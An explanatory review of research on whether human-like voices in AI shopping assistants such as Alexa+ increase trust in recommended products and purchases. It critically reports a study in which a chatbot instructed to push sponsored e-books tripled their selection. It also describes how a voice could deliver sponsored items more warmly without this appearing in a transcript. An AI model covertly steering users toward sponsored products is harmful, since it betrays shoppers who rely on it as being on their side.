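# Human-like AI voice assistants and consumer trust in recommended products

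## What a shopping voice assistant does and what makes it sound human

A voice assistant is software that takes spoken requests and answers in speech. It can run on a speaker, phone, car or television. For years people used voice assistants mainly for timers, music and the weather, but several now also search shops, recommend products and place orders. Amazon's Alexa is the best known of these.

Many of these assistants sound much like people. They have names, they say "I", and their voices rise and fall in roughly the right places. Marketers hope that shoppers will trust a voice that seems to belong to a person, and will then trust the products it recommends. People who worry about manipulation fear the same thing. Both groups assume that human-likeness, meaning how closely an assistant's voice, wording and behaviour resemble a person's, changes what people think of a product and whether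 they buy it.

That assumption is harder to test than it looks, because a talking assistant both resembles a person and gives its recommendation aloud, while a web page does neither. If people buy more from the assistant, either difference could be the reason.

### One request, from speech to checkout

Suppose someone says to the speaker on the kitchen counter, "find me headphones under $100."

A speech-recognition model first converts the shopper's recorded speech into the most likely sentence. Mistakes here are annoying, such as a search for headphones over $100 when the shopper said "under", but they don't favour any particular seller. This step also doesn't make the assistant sound human, because the shopper hasn't heard it speak yet.

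A language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, then turns the shopper's words into a search by identifying a product type and a price ceiling. It may add what the company has stored about the customer, such as the phone the headphones must work with. The system then retrieves matching products from a catalogue. A commercial interest can enter here without the shopper noticing, because someone has decided whose goods the catalogue holds and which assistants may search it. Companies already fight over this access. Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, reports that Amazon shut Meta's shopping agent out of its site in September. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects the company's own assistant to be the main one people use to buy from its store.

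Next comes ranking. Reviews, price, delivery time and past purchases may all count towards a product's place in the order, and so may a payment. In August 2025 Amazon Ads, in *Alexa+ tests product discovery through conversational AI* (2025), announced that people who asked Alexa+ for product recommendations would get a mix of organic and sponsored options. (Alexa+ is the newer Alexa, which runs on generative AI. The mix began in the United States on the Echo Show, a speaker with a screen.)

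The order of products probably matters more to a listener than to a reader, since no assistant can sensibly read out forty pairs of headphones. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, points out that a text message has room for only a few products, so the ones Amazon's system mentions get almost all the attention. A spoken reply has, if anything, less room. Order may have a similar effect on televisions, where viewers take the top suggestion more often with Alexa+, according to Rijo (2026), in *Fire TV users pick Alexa's top result 40% more often with Alexa+*. But better suggestions would explain that result as well as more persuasive ones would, and less is at stake in choosing something to watch than in choosing headphones.

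Once the system has its short list, a language model writes the answer. This is the first place where a designer can make the assistant sound more human, and it's also a very good place to add a sales pitch. The model can describe the same product by saying "The first result costs $79 and has 4.5 stars" or "I'd go for these, you'll love them on the train."

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that moved sponsored titles towards the top, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would give. With a chatbot that showed the sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, and the difference from search could easily be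 noise. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose the sponsored books, 61.2% did. Order had much less effect than persuasion here, but it may well matter more by ear, because a listener can't swipe through a row of books as these participants could. The chatbot also gave its advice in writing, so the result shows how much wording can influence choices without a voice.

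Speech synthesis then turns the written answer into sound. Most of what people mean by a "human-like voice" comes from this step. In principle, a company could also use this step to promote a product. It could have the assistant read the description of the sponsored headphones more enthusiastically than the others, and a transcript would not show the difference.

The last step, payment, can be very short. Amazon Ads, in *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026), gives the example of a customer who says "show me mirrorless cameras", sees a sponsored camera among the results, asks about it and says "add it to my cart". Amazon already has the customer's address and card details. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes a purchase spread over days, in which a shopper sets a price alert for a laptop in the Amazon app, an Echo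 device later announces that the price has dropped, and the shopper tells Alexa to buy it. This convenience also removes most of the moments when a shopper might have stopped to read a review.

### Who sells and advertises by voice

Amazon uses its voice assistant for both shopping and advertising. Axios reports that customers with an Echo Show can browse, compare and buy by voice, touch or a combination. Amazon Ads offers "Alexa+ Conversational Ads" in audio and static forms, and automatically enrols advertisers with existing sponsored-ad campaigns. In June 2026, Amazon introduced a format in which the customer sees an ad on an Echo Show, asks about it and completes the purchase without leaving the conversation (Amazon Ads, *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets*, 2026). The pizza chain Papa Johns was among the first to use it.

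Google is further along with selling than with advertising in its assistant, Gemini. Users in Canada can buy from several retailers inside the Gemini app and pay with Google Pay (Quintet, 2026, *Google AI Mode and Gemini Direct Checkout Launches in Canada*). In the United States, Gemini's "task mode" can pay by card and call businesses on the user's behalf in all but five states (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). So far, Google has put ads in AI Mode, its conversational form of search, where Rijo counted four sponsored placements in a single answer (2026, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*). Gemini is next to get ads, according to Adegbola (2026, *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app*).

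OpenAI's ChatGPT can hold a spoken conversation, but its ads are visual. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they appear with a label below a response, only on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan, and do not influence the answer. OpenAI lists the parts of an ad as the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a description, an image and a landing page. Ads may not remain purely visual, as OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, from September 2026, announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", with which a person can start a conversation after clicking an ad. A business sponsors the agent, so that conversation is no longer separate from the advertiser's interest.

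It is hard to say how many people shop by voice. Constantin reports that more than 400 million customers used Amazon's Alexa for Shopping in the twelve months to October 2026. But Amazon formed that product in May 2026 by merging Alexa+ with Rufus, a shopping chatbot in its app and on its website, and Amazon Ads reports that Rufus alone had over 300 million customers in 2025. The total is therefore only a loose upper limit on the number who shop by voice. Jassy also told analysts that US customers who use the assistant spend 50% more per order than those who don't. This compares different people, who may be buying different things, and someone choosing a television has more reason to consult an assistant than someone reordering soap.

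The figures are better for AI shopping in general. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that roughly 23% bought something with its help in December 2025. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by October 2026, and its ads ran in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

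*AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most shoppers still verify AI recommendations before they buy, especially for expensive or health-related items. Consumers reject about six in ten suggested products, according to *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). Rejection doesn't necessarily mean distrust, since a shopper who hears three suggestions and happily buys one has rejected two thirds of them. *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations* (Walk-Morris, 2026) covers a SmartCustomer survey in which some shoppers who followed the advice came to regret it. All three reports concern AI shopping assistants in general, so they provide a baseline for consumer caution but don't measure the effect of a voice.

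### The features that make an assistant seem human

Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, says in LSE's *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (2025) that designers carefully engineer pitch, rhythm, pacing and pauses. Schmitt says that what makes a voice convincing is "rarely one feature alone". This complicates experiments, which would ideally change one feature at a time, and makes it useful to group the features roughly.

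Some features that make an assistant sound human are acoustic. Timbre is the quality that lets a listener tell two speakers apart when they say the same word at the same pitch. Prosody is the pitch, pace, rhythm and stress of speech, and it distinguishes "these are *good*" from "*these* are good". Audible breaths and small hesitations are also acoustic features. They carry no information about the product, so a designer would include them only to make the voice sound human.

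Linguistic features are in the words themselves, so a typed chatbot can have all of them. "I", "we", small talk, jokes and compliments are all social cues, which are features people normally encounter in other people. One of Alexa+'s advertising formats is named after such a cue, "by the way", which speakers use to introduce something that has just occurred to them. MediaPost's *Amazon Brings Voice Assistant To The Web, Expanding Ad Reach* lists the format as "By The Way Voice Suggestions".

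The persona is the character that the voice and words suggest: a name, a gender, an age, perhaps an accent or a job. Companies choose these too, often following stereotypes. Schmitt points to studies that found male voices in security functions and female voices in domestic ones. The choice may affect how expert a shopping assistant seems as well as how likeable it is. Listeners may assume that a young male voice is knowledgeable about headphones and an older female voice about prams, regardless of what information the software has.

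Finally, conversational behaviour can make an assistant sound human. People answer quickly, cope with interruptions and remember what someone said a minute ago. Assistants were long bad at this, and companies are still working on it. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a November update to Google's home assistant that fixed a fault with follow-up commands and made its storytelling more expressive. Some assistants can also use earlier conversations. In the Papa Johns example from Amazon Ads, Alexa draws on them to suggest a large pepperoni pizza. Customers may see this as attentive, as they would if a waiter remembered their usual order. But memory also improves the suggestion, so if a customer then trusts the assistant more, it's hard to know whether the cause is its human-like behaviour or the better suggestion.

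### How machines produce speech

The older method, concatenative synthesis, builds sentences from recordings. An actor reads aloud for many hours, and engineers cut the recordings into short pieces, often running from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next. To say a new sentence the program looks for the sequence of pieces u₁, u₂, … uₙ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ T(uᵢ) + Σ J(uᵢ₋₁, uᵢ)

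T is the penalty for a piece that fits badly with the sound, pitch or length the sentence needs at that point, and J is the penalty for a bad join between neighbouring pieces. The resulting speech has a real person's timbre because a real person made every sound in it, but its prosody is unconvincing. The pieces come from sentences about other things, the joins are sometimes audible, and the program can't produce an enthusiastic reading if the actor never recorded one.

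Neural speech synthesis generates the sound itself instead of pasting recorded pieces together. Engineers train a network on recordings paired with their transcripts, and it learns to predict how a sentence should sound. Often, one network converts the text into a spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has at each frequency over time, and a second network converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. WaveNet, which the laboratory DeepMind presented in 2016, was an early and influential network of the second kind. Because the system generates new prosody each time, a designer can request a warmer, slower or more excited version of the same sentence without bringing the actor back.

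Both methods start from finished text. Newer models, such as OpenAI's well-known GPT-4o, released in 2024, take in audio and produce audio without having to convert everything to text in between. If a shopper sighs while saying "fine, whatever," a transcript omits the sigh, but a model that receives the audio can respond to it. Such a model can also laugh or change its tone halfway through a sentence. It produces wording and delivery in one step, not two as in the headphones example, so a company can no longer inspect the sales pitch by reading the text alone.

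The age of the voice technology affects how a study's results should be interpreted. In an experiment that compared a recorded human with a concatenative voice, the synthetic voice sounded mechanical and may have been harder to understand. People may have preferred the human simply because they caught all the words. In a similar experiment with neural speech, listeners may struggle to tell the two voices apart.

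### What researchers measure, and how

Human-likeness is a property of the assistant's design, while anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to it. Either can occur without the other. People scold vacuum cleaners, which aren't designed to seem human, and a listener can hear a flawless human-like voice and still think of the assistant only as software. Social presence is a related response, the sense of being with another social being during an interaction.

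Trust here means willingness to depend on the assistant, based on beliefs about its competence, goodwill and honesty. For the headphones, this means believing that the assistant can tell a good pair from a bad one, is on the shopper's side, and would mention a payment from the manufacturer. A friendly voice could plausibly raise the belief in its goodwill without changing the belief in its competence. Reliance means acting on the advice, so someone who tells a researcher "I'd never trust Alexa" and then buys the first pair it names is still relying on it. Schmitt wants users to have calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the quality of the advice, so more trust isn't automatically better.

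Purchase intention is a person's stated likelihood of buying, usually on a scale from one to seven. It's a very common measure because it's easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether the person actually buys. The e-book experiment came closer to measuring a purchase because participants could receive the book as a result of their choice.

That experiment was between-subjects, so each person encountered only one version of the system, which the researchers assigned at random. With enough people, random assignment evens out age, income, taste and everything else, so a difference between the groups must come from the versions, apart from chance. The experiment can't show which part of a version caused the difference. If the human-like assistant had a nicer voice, a name and better jokes, the experiment measures only their combined effect.

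In a survey model, researchers ask people who already use an assistant how human it seems, how much they trust it and how likely they are to buy, then fit a set of equations to the answers. This can show that the answers are correlated, but not which of the three came first, and people who are fond of their assistant tend to give high ratings on every question.

Researchers use mediation analysis to investigate whether one variable affects another through a third, such as whether voice affects intention through trust. In the simplest version, a is the effect of the voice on trust, and b is how much intention differs between people who heard the same voice but are one point apart on trust. The effect through trust is a × b, and the total effect of the voice is a × b plus any effect through other routes. If the human-like voice raises trust by half a point, and each extra point of trust goes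 with 0.4 points more intention, the effect through trust is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. The estimate of b is the weak part because researchers can assign voices at random but usually can't assign trust, so b is a correlation even in a proper experiment. For example, people who were already keen on new headphones may report both more trust and more intention.

### The claim as a chain

The idea that a human-like voice sells products is really four claims in a row:

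1. The voice makes the assistant seem like a person.
2. People trust an assistant that seems like a person more than one that doesn't.
3. That trust improves their opinion of the product the assistant recommends.
4. The better opinion changes what they choose.

Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A voice can seem human but pushy. Someone can trust Alexa's weather forecast but see no reason to trust its advice on headphones, or like the headphones but find them too expensive.

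Even if every link in the chain holds, the effect tends to shrink along the way. In a linear chain where each step affects only the next, the effects multiply. If a change of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much people's answers vary) produces a change of 0.4 standard deviations at each of four links, which psychologists would consider respectable, the overall effect is 0.4⁴, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Most experiments are far too small to detect that. A strong result on trust is therefore weak evidence about sales. This calculation would mislead if the voice also affected choices in other ways, for instance by holding attention or making shopping more pleasant, which is one reason to measure choices directly.

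The rival explanation is that speech itself leads people to accept a recommendation. Listeners can't skim, because the assistant sets the pace. It names two or three products and moves on, so they have to remember the prices to compare them. Taking the first suggestion is easier, and it would be just as easy if the voice sounded robotic.

The two explanations, speech in general and a human-like voice, are easy to confuse. In the LSE interview, Schmitt calls voice "the most natural and effortless modality", which is about speech in general. The article also reports that people are more likely to overestimate a system the more lifelike its voice is. Both explanations could be true, but Schmitt describes that research as a review of earlier studies and real-world cases, across uses as different as surgery and finance, so it can't show how much each contributes when someone is buying headphones.

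An experiment could separate the effect of speech from the effect of human-likeness by giving three groups the same recommendation in the same words. One group would read it, another would hear it in a flat, mechanical but perfectly clear voice, and the third would hear it in a human-like voice. The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of speech, and the difference between the last two would be the effect of human-likeness. A study that compares only text with a human-like voice measures both effects together, and later analysis cannot reliably separate them.

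## Whether a human-like voice makes people trust the assistant

Experiments on trust rarely compare text, a mechanical voice and a more human-like voice in the same study. Some compare text with a voice, and others compare the two kinds of voice. They usually ask in a single questionnaire whether the assistant seems like a person and whether people trust it, so it's easiest to test together whether a human-like voice makes the assistant seem more like a person and whether that increases trust. Listeners tend to find a human-like voice more like a person, and they often like it better. Whether they also trust it more is much less clear, and a lot of the evidence that they do comes from surveys that can't tell cause from effect.

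### Why a voice might evoke a person

In the 1990s the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues tested whether people follow the same rules with computers as with each other. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the results: people thought better of a computer labelled "teammate", preferred computers that flattered them, and applied gender stereotypes to computers with a male or female voice. People don't have to mistake a computer for a person to respond this way. In a 2003 study by Lee and Nass, cited in *The effect of anthropomorphism of virtual voice assistants on perceived safety* (Calahorra Candao and Martín de Hoyos), participants treated a computer like a human being even though they knew its voice was synthetic.

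This work led to a theory called "computers are social actors", which holds that people follow social rules out of habit. A voice or a compliment triggers the habit, and people respond before considering whether it makes sense to be polite to a computer.

The theory predicts that people will give some of the trust they give each other to anything that talks to them, including a shopping assistant. Most people assume that a stranger who recommends a pair of headphones is sincere, and they may assume the same of Alexa. The theory's prediction about a *more* human-like voice is less clear. If a few cues are enough to trigger this response, a mechanical voice already gets the full benefit and a more human-like one adds nothing. If every extra cue strengthens the response, the more human-like voice should win more trust.

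Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, use the theory that people respond socially to technology to explain why people might trust agents more when they seem more human. Haresamudram and colleagues found no reliable difference in trust between mechanical and human voices, and they count that as support for the theory too. The main objection to using the theory here is that it fits both results, so it can't help anyone choose between two voices. Two older objections are that the original findings may not replicate consistently, and that people may respond socially to a technology only until they understand it, a point long-time users of voice assistants may have reached.

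*On Seeing Human* (Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors to explain why people anthropomorphise some things and not others, and why some people do it more. The first is knowledge. People know much more about humans than about smart speakers, so when a speaker resembles a person, they fill the gaps with what they know about people. The second is the wish to understand and predict things, which grows stronger when a device behaves unexpectedly. The third is the wish for company.

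The theory therefore predicts that a human-like voice will make an assistant seem more like a person, especially to listeners who are lonely or who can't work out what the assistant will do next. The effect should be weaker for listeners who understand the software well. But the theory doesn't explain why people would trust an assistant that seems like a person. A human-like voice could remind shoppers of a generous friend or of a salesperson on commission. To fill this gap, Calahorra Candao and Martín de Hoyos suggest that a human-like device feels more predictable and therefore safer. That's plausible, but it's an extra claim that needs its own evidence.

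### Whether listeners hear a person

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults a system's answers to 20 questions about cooking, travel, careers, illnesses and medication. About half of them only read the answers, while the rest also heard a neural voice read them aloud. Afterwards, everyone rated the system on pairs of opposites, such as "fake" and "natural" or "machine-like" and "human-like". The voice made the system seem only slightly more human, with the two groups about half a point apart on a scale that ran to 25.

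The researchers also had the system introduce its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The wording made no detectable difference, though people may have stopped noticing a phrase that came up twenty times.

Age affected how human the system seemed more than the voice did. Participants aged 18 to 26 rated its human-likeness 1.14 points below average, while those who heard the voice rated it only 0.27 points above average. The three-factor theory can explain the age difference if younger adults understand software better and so have less need to think of it as a person. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because ratings didn't rise steadily with age. People aged 27 to 42 rated the system about as human as people over 57 did.

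The individual ratings suggest that the voice didn't deeply change how people saw the system. Listeners rated it as more human-like and more competent than readers did, but not as more conscious or lifelike. Even the differences in human-likeness and competence were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for education, race and gender. When participants explained in their own words whether the system seemed like a real person, listeners were also more likely than readers to mention a robotic style.

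This experiment compared a voice with no voice, so it measured the effect of adding speech. Haresamudram and colleagues varied how human the speech sounded. They recorded a man reading the part of Otto, a travel assistant, and produced the same lines with an AI voice generator and with the older text-to-speech program built into Apple's computers. They made a fourth version by distorting the man's recording until it sounded robotic. In a pilot test, 216 people rated short clips on a scale from artificial to lifelike. They rated the human recording well above the AI voice, and the AI voice well above the other two.

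In the main experiment, 785 participants each watched a three-minute video of a customer planning a holiday with Otto. As before, the assistant seemed more human with the AI voice or the recording of a real man than with the older synthetic voice. This time the AI voice seemed almost as human as the recording, and only one of two statistical tests detected a difference. Oddly, Otto seemed slightly more human as a plain loudspeaker than as a humanoid robot.

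Listeners notice synthetic speech more easily when they can compare it directly with a human voice. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, played people an actor's recording and a synthetic version of the same words over a simulated phone line. The synthetic speech came from six current commercial systems, yet listeners picked it as the more human of the two only 19% of the time. A shopper hears only one voice, so the AI may well pass as human more easily at home than it did in this test.

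People therefore do rate an assistant with a human-like voice as more human-like, though part of this result is close to a tautology. Someone who has just listened to an assistant and is asked to rate it from "machine-like" to "human-like" will probably rate the voice. They may not attribute feelings or intentions to the software, but the remaining steps from voice to trust require that they do.

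### From seeming human to earning trust

Haresamudram and colleagues measured trust in Otto with two sets of questions, one suited to a person (competence, goodwill and integrity) and one suited to a machine (functionality, helpfulness and reliability). Participants liked Otto more with the AI voice or the human recording than with the older synthetic voice, but neither measure of trust differed significantly between the three voices.

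The distorted voice is even harder to reconcile with the idea that people trust what sounds human. The researchers left it out of their main analysis because 32 participants complained, unprompted, that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. When they put it back in, trust in Otto as a person still didn't vary with the voice, but trust in Otto as a machine did, although no two voices differed clearly.

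This null result is stronger evidence against a moderate effect of voice on trust than against a small one. The experiment had almost 200 people per voice. If the most human-like voice raised trust by 0.4 standard deviations, the size assumed at each link in the earlier calculation, a simple comparison of two groups this large would detect the effect about 97% of the time. It could easily miss an effect of 0.1 or 0.2. Another limitation is that Otto never made a mistake. In most groups the median trust rating was 6 out of 7, so a better voice had little room to improve it. A voice may matter more when people have no good evidence about an assistant's competence, as is often the case when someone asks it about headphones for the first time.

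The choice of voices could also have affected the result. Girard and colleagues tested eight voices from each company and found that voices from the same system differed from one another almost as much as the systems did. An experiment with only one AI voice and one human speaker can't separate the effect of a human voice from the effect of that particular man's voice.

Comparing text with speech gives a slightly more favourable result. In the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people who heard the voice rated the answers as a little more accurate. But they didn't consider the answers less risky to follow, and they were just as likely to say they would check them elsewhere. The researchers report differences in overall trustworthiness only between generations. Baby Boomers rated the system as more human than average but its answers as less accurate, which doesn't fit easily with the idea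 that human-likeness leads to trust. The participants also came from a larger group whose data the team had already published, so the result doesn't independently confirm the earlier one.

Speech may matter more when something goes wrong. Haresamudram and colleagues cite an experiment in which, after a robot failed at its task, people kept trusting it if it could talk but trusted it less if it was silent. People might be just as lenient with a shopping assistant that recommends bad headphones in a pleasant voice. But the experiment again compared speech with silence, and people might have forgiven a robot with a mechanical voice just as readily.

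### The uncanny valley

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, but find them eerie when they are almost human. People warm to them again only when they can hardly tell them from a person. This dip is called the "uncanny valley" because it looks like a valley on a graph of affinity against human-likeness. If people respond to voices in the same way, a company that makes a mechanical voice more human-like could lose trust before it gains any.

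Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of eeriness and trust. Many found that people trust an eerie agent less, while others found no effect. Several studies didn't make participants uneasy, so they couldn't test how uneasiness affects trust. Most of the reviewed studies used still pictures or imaginary scenarios, and most measured trust by asking participants about it.

The review also sets out what would count as evidence of a valley. An experiment needs at least three or at least five levels of human-likeness, depending on the methodologist. It also needs separate ratings of how human each level seems, a direct measure of eeriness, and a dip towards the human end of the scale. Many voice studies compare only two voices, which can't show a valley because a straight line always fits two points. *Talking body* had three usable voices but no measure of eeriness. People liked the AI voice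 about as much as the real man's, so there was no sign of a dip in liking. Alipour and colleagues also cite earlier speech research that found the most human-like voices don't consistently seem eerie.

In *A New Uncanny Valley?*, Do, McMahan and Wisniewski (2022) tested the idea with a virtual human who delivered persuasive arguments in concatenative speech, neural speech or a recorded human voice. According to Speech Technology's *Has Speech Crossed the Uncanny Valley*, the more human-sounding synthetic speech did not necessarily make a better impression. This casts doubt on the assumption that each generation of speech synthesis will win more trust than the last, but it doesn't show that people trust a plainer voice more. The experiment had only 79 participants, divided by type of speech and listener's gender into six groups of about 13 people.

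Unlike a smart speaker, a virtual human also has a visible body that its voice has to match. In *The Uncanny Effect of Speech*, real speech improved people's impressions of a real human face, but machine-like speech worsened their impressions of virtual faces. Because a smart speaker has no face, the uncanny valley seems reasonable to test for in a talking avatar but a poor explanation for why people do or don't trust Alexa.

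### Tone, intonation and speed

Some researchers have varied more specific features of a voice than its human-likeness. In *Building Trust Through Voice*, Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024) asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant. Each participant heard reviews in a positive (happy or excited), neutral or negative (sad or frustrated) tone. Listeners found the positive and neutral voices about equally attractive and the negative ones less so. People who found a voice more attractive also rated the assistant as more trustworthy. The apparent age and gender of the voice had no detectable effect on trust.

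The positive voices read only favourable reviews and the negative voices read only unfavourable ones, so comparing the voices also partly compares the reviews, although the statistical model was meant to adjust for this. The unfavourable reviews alone give a cleaner comparison. For those, people preferred a neutral voice to a frustrated one, even though frustration is probably the more human reaction to a faulty product. Some participants said they took a calm voice as a sign of fairness, so calmness may be a better way for a shopping assistant to earn trust than enthusiasm.

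Intonation, the rise and fall of pitch, seems to matter in combination with speed. *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants* (2026) describes an online experiment with 580 people, in which the assistant spoke fast or slowly and with more or less intonation. More intonation made a fast-talking assistant more attractive as a companion. The researchers call this parasocial attraction, after the one-sided "parasocial" friendships people form with figures such as television presenters. Participants who felt more of this attraction also reported more trust. In the listening tests by Girard and colleagues, people similarly preferred to talk to agents who spoke faster, paused less between clauses and varied their pitch more, but those tests didn't measure trust.

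In both trust experiments, the researchers randomly assigned the voice but not the attraction, so the effect of voice on attraction is clearly causal, but the link from attraction to trust may not be. A listener who already trusts Alexa may find its voice more pleasant for that reason.

Haresamudram and colleagues also cite a more troubling experiment with a "smiling voice". Listeners can hear when someone smiles while talking. A smile in an agent's voice raised people's trust and sustained it even when they had evidence that the agent didn't deserve it, whereas calibrated trust would have fallen. But this effect came from one specific cue, so a generally more natural voice may not have it.

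### What the Kansas and Zaragoza surveys can show

In October 2026 the University of Kansas announced a study under the headline *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. Andrew Chen, a professor at the university's business school, and his team analysed survey answers from 277 people who use voice assistants. People who thought of their assistant as more human enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk in it and were less inclined to give it up. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk mainly through enjoyment, not directly. Perceived risk fell at an increasing rate as people felt more comfortable.

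Chen says that with a friendlier voice "you also tend to trust it and forget about the security risk", but the survey doesn't quite support that. It measured how risky people believed their assistant to be, and someone can judge a risk to be small without forgetting it. More importantly, people described the assistant they already had, and the researchers didn't change its voice to see whether trust changed.

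It's worth seeing exactly why this leaves the causal order open, because many studies of voice assistants use the same method. Let H be perceived human-likeness, E enjoyment and R perceived risk, and ignore the curve for simplicity. If human-likeness affects perceived risk only through enjoyment, the correlation between H and R must be the product of the other two correlations:

r(H,R) = r(H,E) × r(E,R)

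Suppose human-likeness and enjoyment correlate at 0.6, and enjoyment and risk at −0.5. The model then predicts a correlation of −0.3 between human-likeness and risk. If the observed correlation is also −0.3, the model fits perfectly.

If the arrows are reversed, people who don't worry about security enjoy their assistant more, and people who enjoy it come to think of it as almost human. The predicted correlation between worrying about security and seeing the assistant as human is still 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3. It's also −0.3 if enjoyment comes first and produces both the impression of a person and the lack of worry. All these models fit equally well, so measures of fit can't be used to tell which is right. Chen's team ran additional robustness checks, but these test whether a pattern survives different statistical choices, not which variable causes which.

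Researchers use theory to decide the direction of causation, and plausible theories disagree. In the Kansas model, seeing the assistant as human leads people to enjoy it, whereas in *Evoking trust in smart voice assistants*, feeling attracted to the assistant leads people to see it as human.

The study by Calahorra Candao and Martín de Hoyos, of the University of Zaragoza, is closer to shopping. In June 2022, they had people in Spain listen to Alexa, Google's assistant or Siri reading product reviews, without telling them which assistant they were hearing. Participants then rated the voice and their intentions on seven-point scales. In the resulting model, a human-like voice was associated with social presence, social presence with friendliness, friendliness with a feeling of safety, and safety with the intention to shop by voice. Each association was statistically significant.

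If a human-like voice were linked to shopping intention only through this chain, the two should correlate at about 0.31, the product of the published correlations between neighbouring steps (0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.73). They actually correlate at 0.45. A human-like voice may also encourage shopping in some other way, or people who like voice assistants may have given higher ratings on every measure.

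The friendliness and safety scales both include a statement about trust, which inflates the correlation between them. The friendliness scale includes "The assistant's voice would make me trust them", and the safety scale includes "I would trust personal information to this VA [virtual assistant]". Participants rated the voices just below the middle of the scale for sounding human, and their intention to shop by voice was lower still.

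Calahorra Candao and Martín de Hoyos assigned the three assistants to participants at random. They tested whether the steps in the model were equally strong for each assistant and found no significant differences. So people who found Siri's voice more human-like also tended to feel safer, much as they did with Alexa's. Random assignment also makes it possible to test whether one voice made people feel safer than another, but the analysis doesn't show this. The three polished commercial voices may have been too alike for that comparison to reveal much anyway.

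### Why the reviews disagree

Haresamudram and colleagues cite the broadest evidence, two meta-analyses that each pool the results of many studies. Both found that human-likeness had a positive effect on trust. One covered 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized effect. The other covered 108 samples of people dealing with service robots, chatbots and other AI, about 11,000 people in all.

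A newer review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It covers 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, five of which dealt with anthropomorphism. In one experiment, a mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance didn't affect trusting behaviour. In another, human-like explanations produced no more trust than other explanations. In a third, presenting the adviser as human affected whether people took its advice, but only when the researchers controlled for how competent it seemed. The clearest positive result came from a study of people who already used a virtual assistant, in which those who saw it as more human also thought it had more integrity.

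Five studies can't overturn two large meta-analyses, but it is suggestive that the survey found the effect and the experiments mostly didn't. The Kansas and Zaragoza surveys differ from *Talking body* in the same way. This pattern would be expected if people who trust their assistant come to see it as human. The meta-analyses also include studies of robots with faces, bodies and gestures, so their average is weak evidence of what happens when only the voice changes.

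Twelve of the 33 studies in the newer review didn't define "trust", and the rest took their definitions from nine different sources, which adds to the confusion. Two of the studies, both in healthcare, compared text with speech directly and found that people trusted or preferred text, partly because it was easier to take in. But these two studies averaged 18 participants and shared four authors, so they amount to one small line of research.

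### Warmth and culture

Human-likeness may change what people expect from an assistant more than it raises or lowers their trust. One experiment in the review by Abramson and colleagues varied how human a chatbot seemed and whether it came across as warm or competent. Warmth earned more trust than competence when the chatbot was human-like, and less when it was machine-like. If that holds for speech, "I'd go for these, you'll love them on the train" might work in a natural voice but sound absurd in a mechanical one, where it would be better to give facts such as the battery life.

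The assistant's role may shape expectations in a similar way. *Trust Differentiation in Human-Computer Interaction* (Nie and Jin, 2026) distinguishes assistants that act as companions from those that act as butlers. People felt cognitive trust in butlers, which rests on a judgement of ability, but they also worried about privacy and loss of control, which made them less willing to keep using these assistants. People who define themselves largely through their relationships with others (an interdependent self-construal) felt more emotional trust in companions.

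Psychologists often associate that outlook with East Asian cultures, but self-construal varies a great deal within any country, and measuring it isn't a substitute for comparing countries. The association is therefore not enough to predict that a friendly assistant will do better in Seoul than in Chicago. The wider literature is little help either, so claims that a human-like voice wins trust "in Asia" or "in the West" are mostly guesswork for now. Only four of the 33 studies in the review by Abramson and colleagues drew all their participants from non-Western countries, and everyone in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues lived in the United States.

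### Liking, stated trust and reliance

Experiments have found that people can like an assistant's voice, say that they trust it, or rely on its advice without doing the other two. Reports about voice assistants often present these responses as stages of one process and cite evidence of one as evidence of the others.

People don't always prefer the voices that sound most human to them. Girard and colleagues asked one group of listeners which of two agents sounded more like a real person, and another group which they would rather talk to. Rime's speech had a 68% chance of beating an average system on sounding human, but only a 49% chance on being preferred. For Google's speech, the chances were 33% and 49%. Listeners could tell the best-liked system, Cartesia's, from the human actor, but they were about as happy to talk to it as to the actor.

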